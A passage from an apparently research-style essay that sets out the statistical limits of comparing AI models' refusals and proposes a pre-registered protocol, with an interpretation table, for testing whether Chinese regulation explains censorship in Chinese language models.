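Questions can also resemble one another. About twenty of Pan and Xu's questions concern Hong Kong, and a model that avoids one may avoid the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that when prompts come in related groups of 25, a correlation of just 0.1 within each group leaves them with 29 percent of the information that the same number of unrelated prompts would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats translations of one question as a related group too.

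Adding questions does not make up for having too few models. *GYROval* (2026) reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking all 70 ways to split their eight models into two groups of four, but the lowest false-alarm rate this method can reach with that many models is 1 in 70, or about 1.4 percent. With three models in each group, it is 1 in 20.

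### A complete protocol

A feasible study could combine these comparisons as follows:

1. **Publish the plan first.** It should include the questions, the grading rules and the main calculation, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.
2. **Write 100 sensitive questions for each regime, each with a matched control.** No more than five should concern the same event. Each question names its country and appears in English, French, and simplified and traditional Chinese.
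3. **Choose open-weight models from at least four developers in each country.** DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could represent China, and OpenAI (with gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Amazon (Ergo) the United States. Running them all without added filters means that neither openness nor hosting separates the groups. The models should also be as close in ability as possible.
4. **Add earlier versions from the same developers.** These should come from before and after August 2023 and February 2024 where such versions exist, with American models from the same months.
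5. **Test the hosted services separately.** Each Chinese model goes through its developer's domestic and overseas services, and Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini through Dutch and American accounts. Mistral alone cannot represent European developers, so the European part relies on this comparison of locations.
6. **Ask each question five times in new conversations.** The 600 questions in four versions produce 12,000 answers per model or service.
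7. **Hide the model's name from the graders.** Two people grade a sample from every model and language, and the study corrects or discards an automated grader that disagrees with them too often.
8. **Average the repeats before comparing models.** The researchers calculate the difference-in-differences for refusals, deflections and false answers, then repeat it with each developer left out in turn.

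The plan should also state what each result would mean:

| Comparison | Would count for an effect of regulation | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Chinese models restrict the listed subjects much more than the controls, whichever developer is left out | The gap is as large on the controls, or depends on one developer |
| Versions before and after a rule | Several Chinese developers change in the way the rule requires, and American ones do not | The change began well before the draft, or American models changed too |
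| Domestic and overseas services | The same weights produce more restricted answers in China | No difference, although this is weak evidence if the company uses one filter everywhere |
| Base model and chatbot | The base model gives facts that the chatbot withholds | The base model lacks the same facts or has the same slant |
| Dutch and American accounts | The service restricts content covered by European law only for Dutch accounts | No difference, although a worldwide policy would look the same |

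If the gap between Chinese and American models is large but did not change around the dates of the rules, that would suggest it comes from training data or from censorship that predates the Measures. If the gap grew after each rule, and mainly on the subjects that rule covered, differences in data and markets would be much less convincing explanations.

Company motives would still be hard to establish from the models' answers alone. A developer might restrict more than the law requires because it fears the CAC or because it wants to please advertisers. Only the first is a response to regulation, but the models could behave identically. The question banks and assessment reports that companies prepare for filing could help distinguish these motives, especially if a restriction first appeared after a model failed one of the filing tests.
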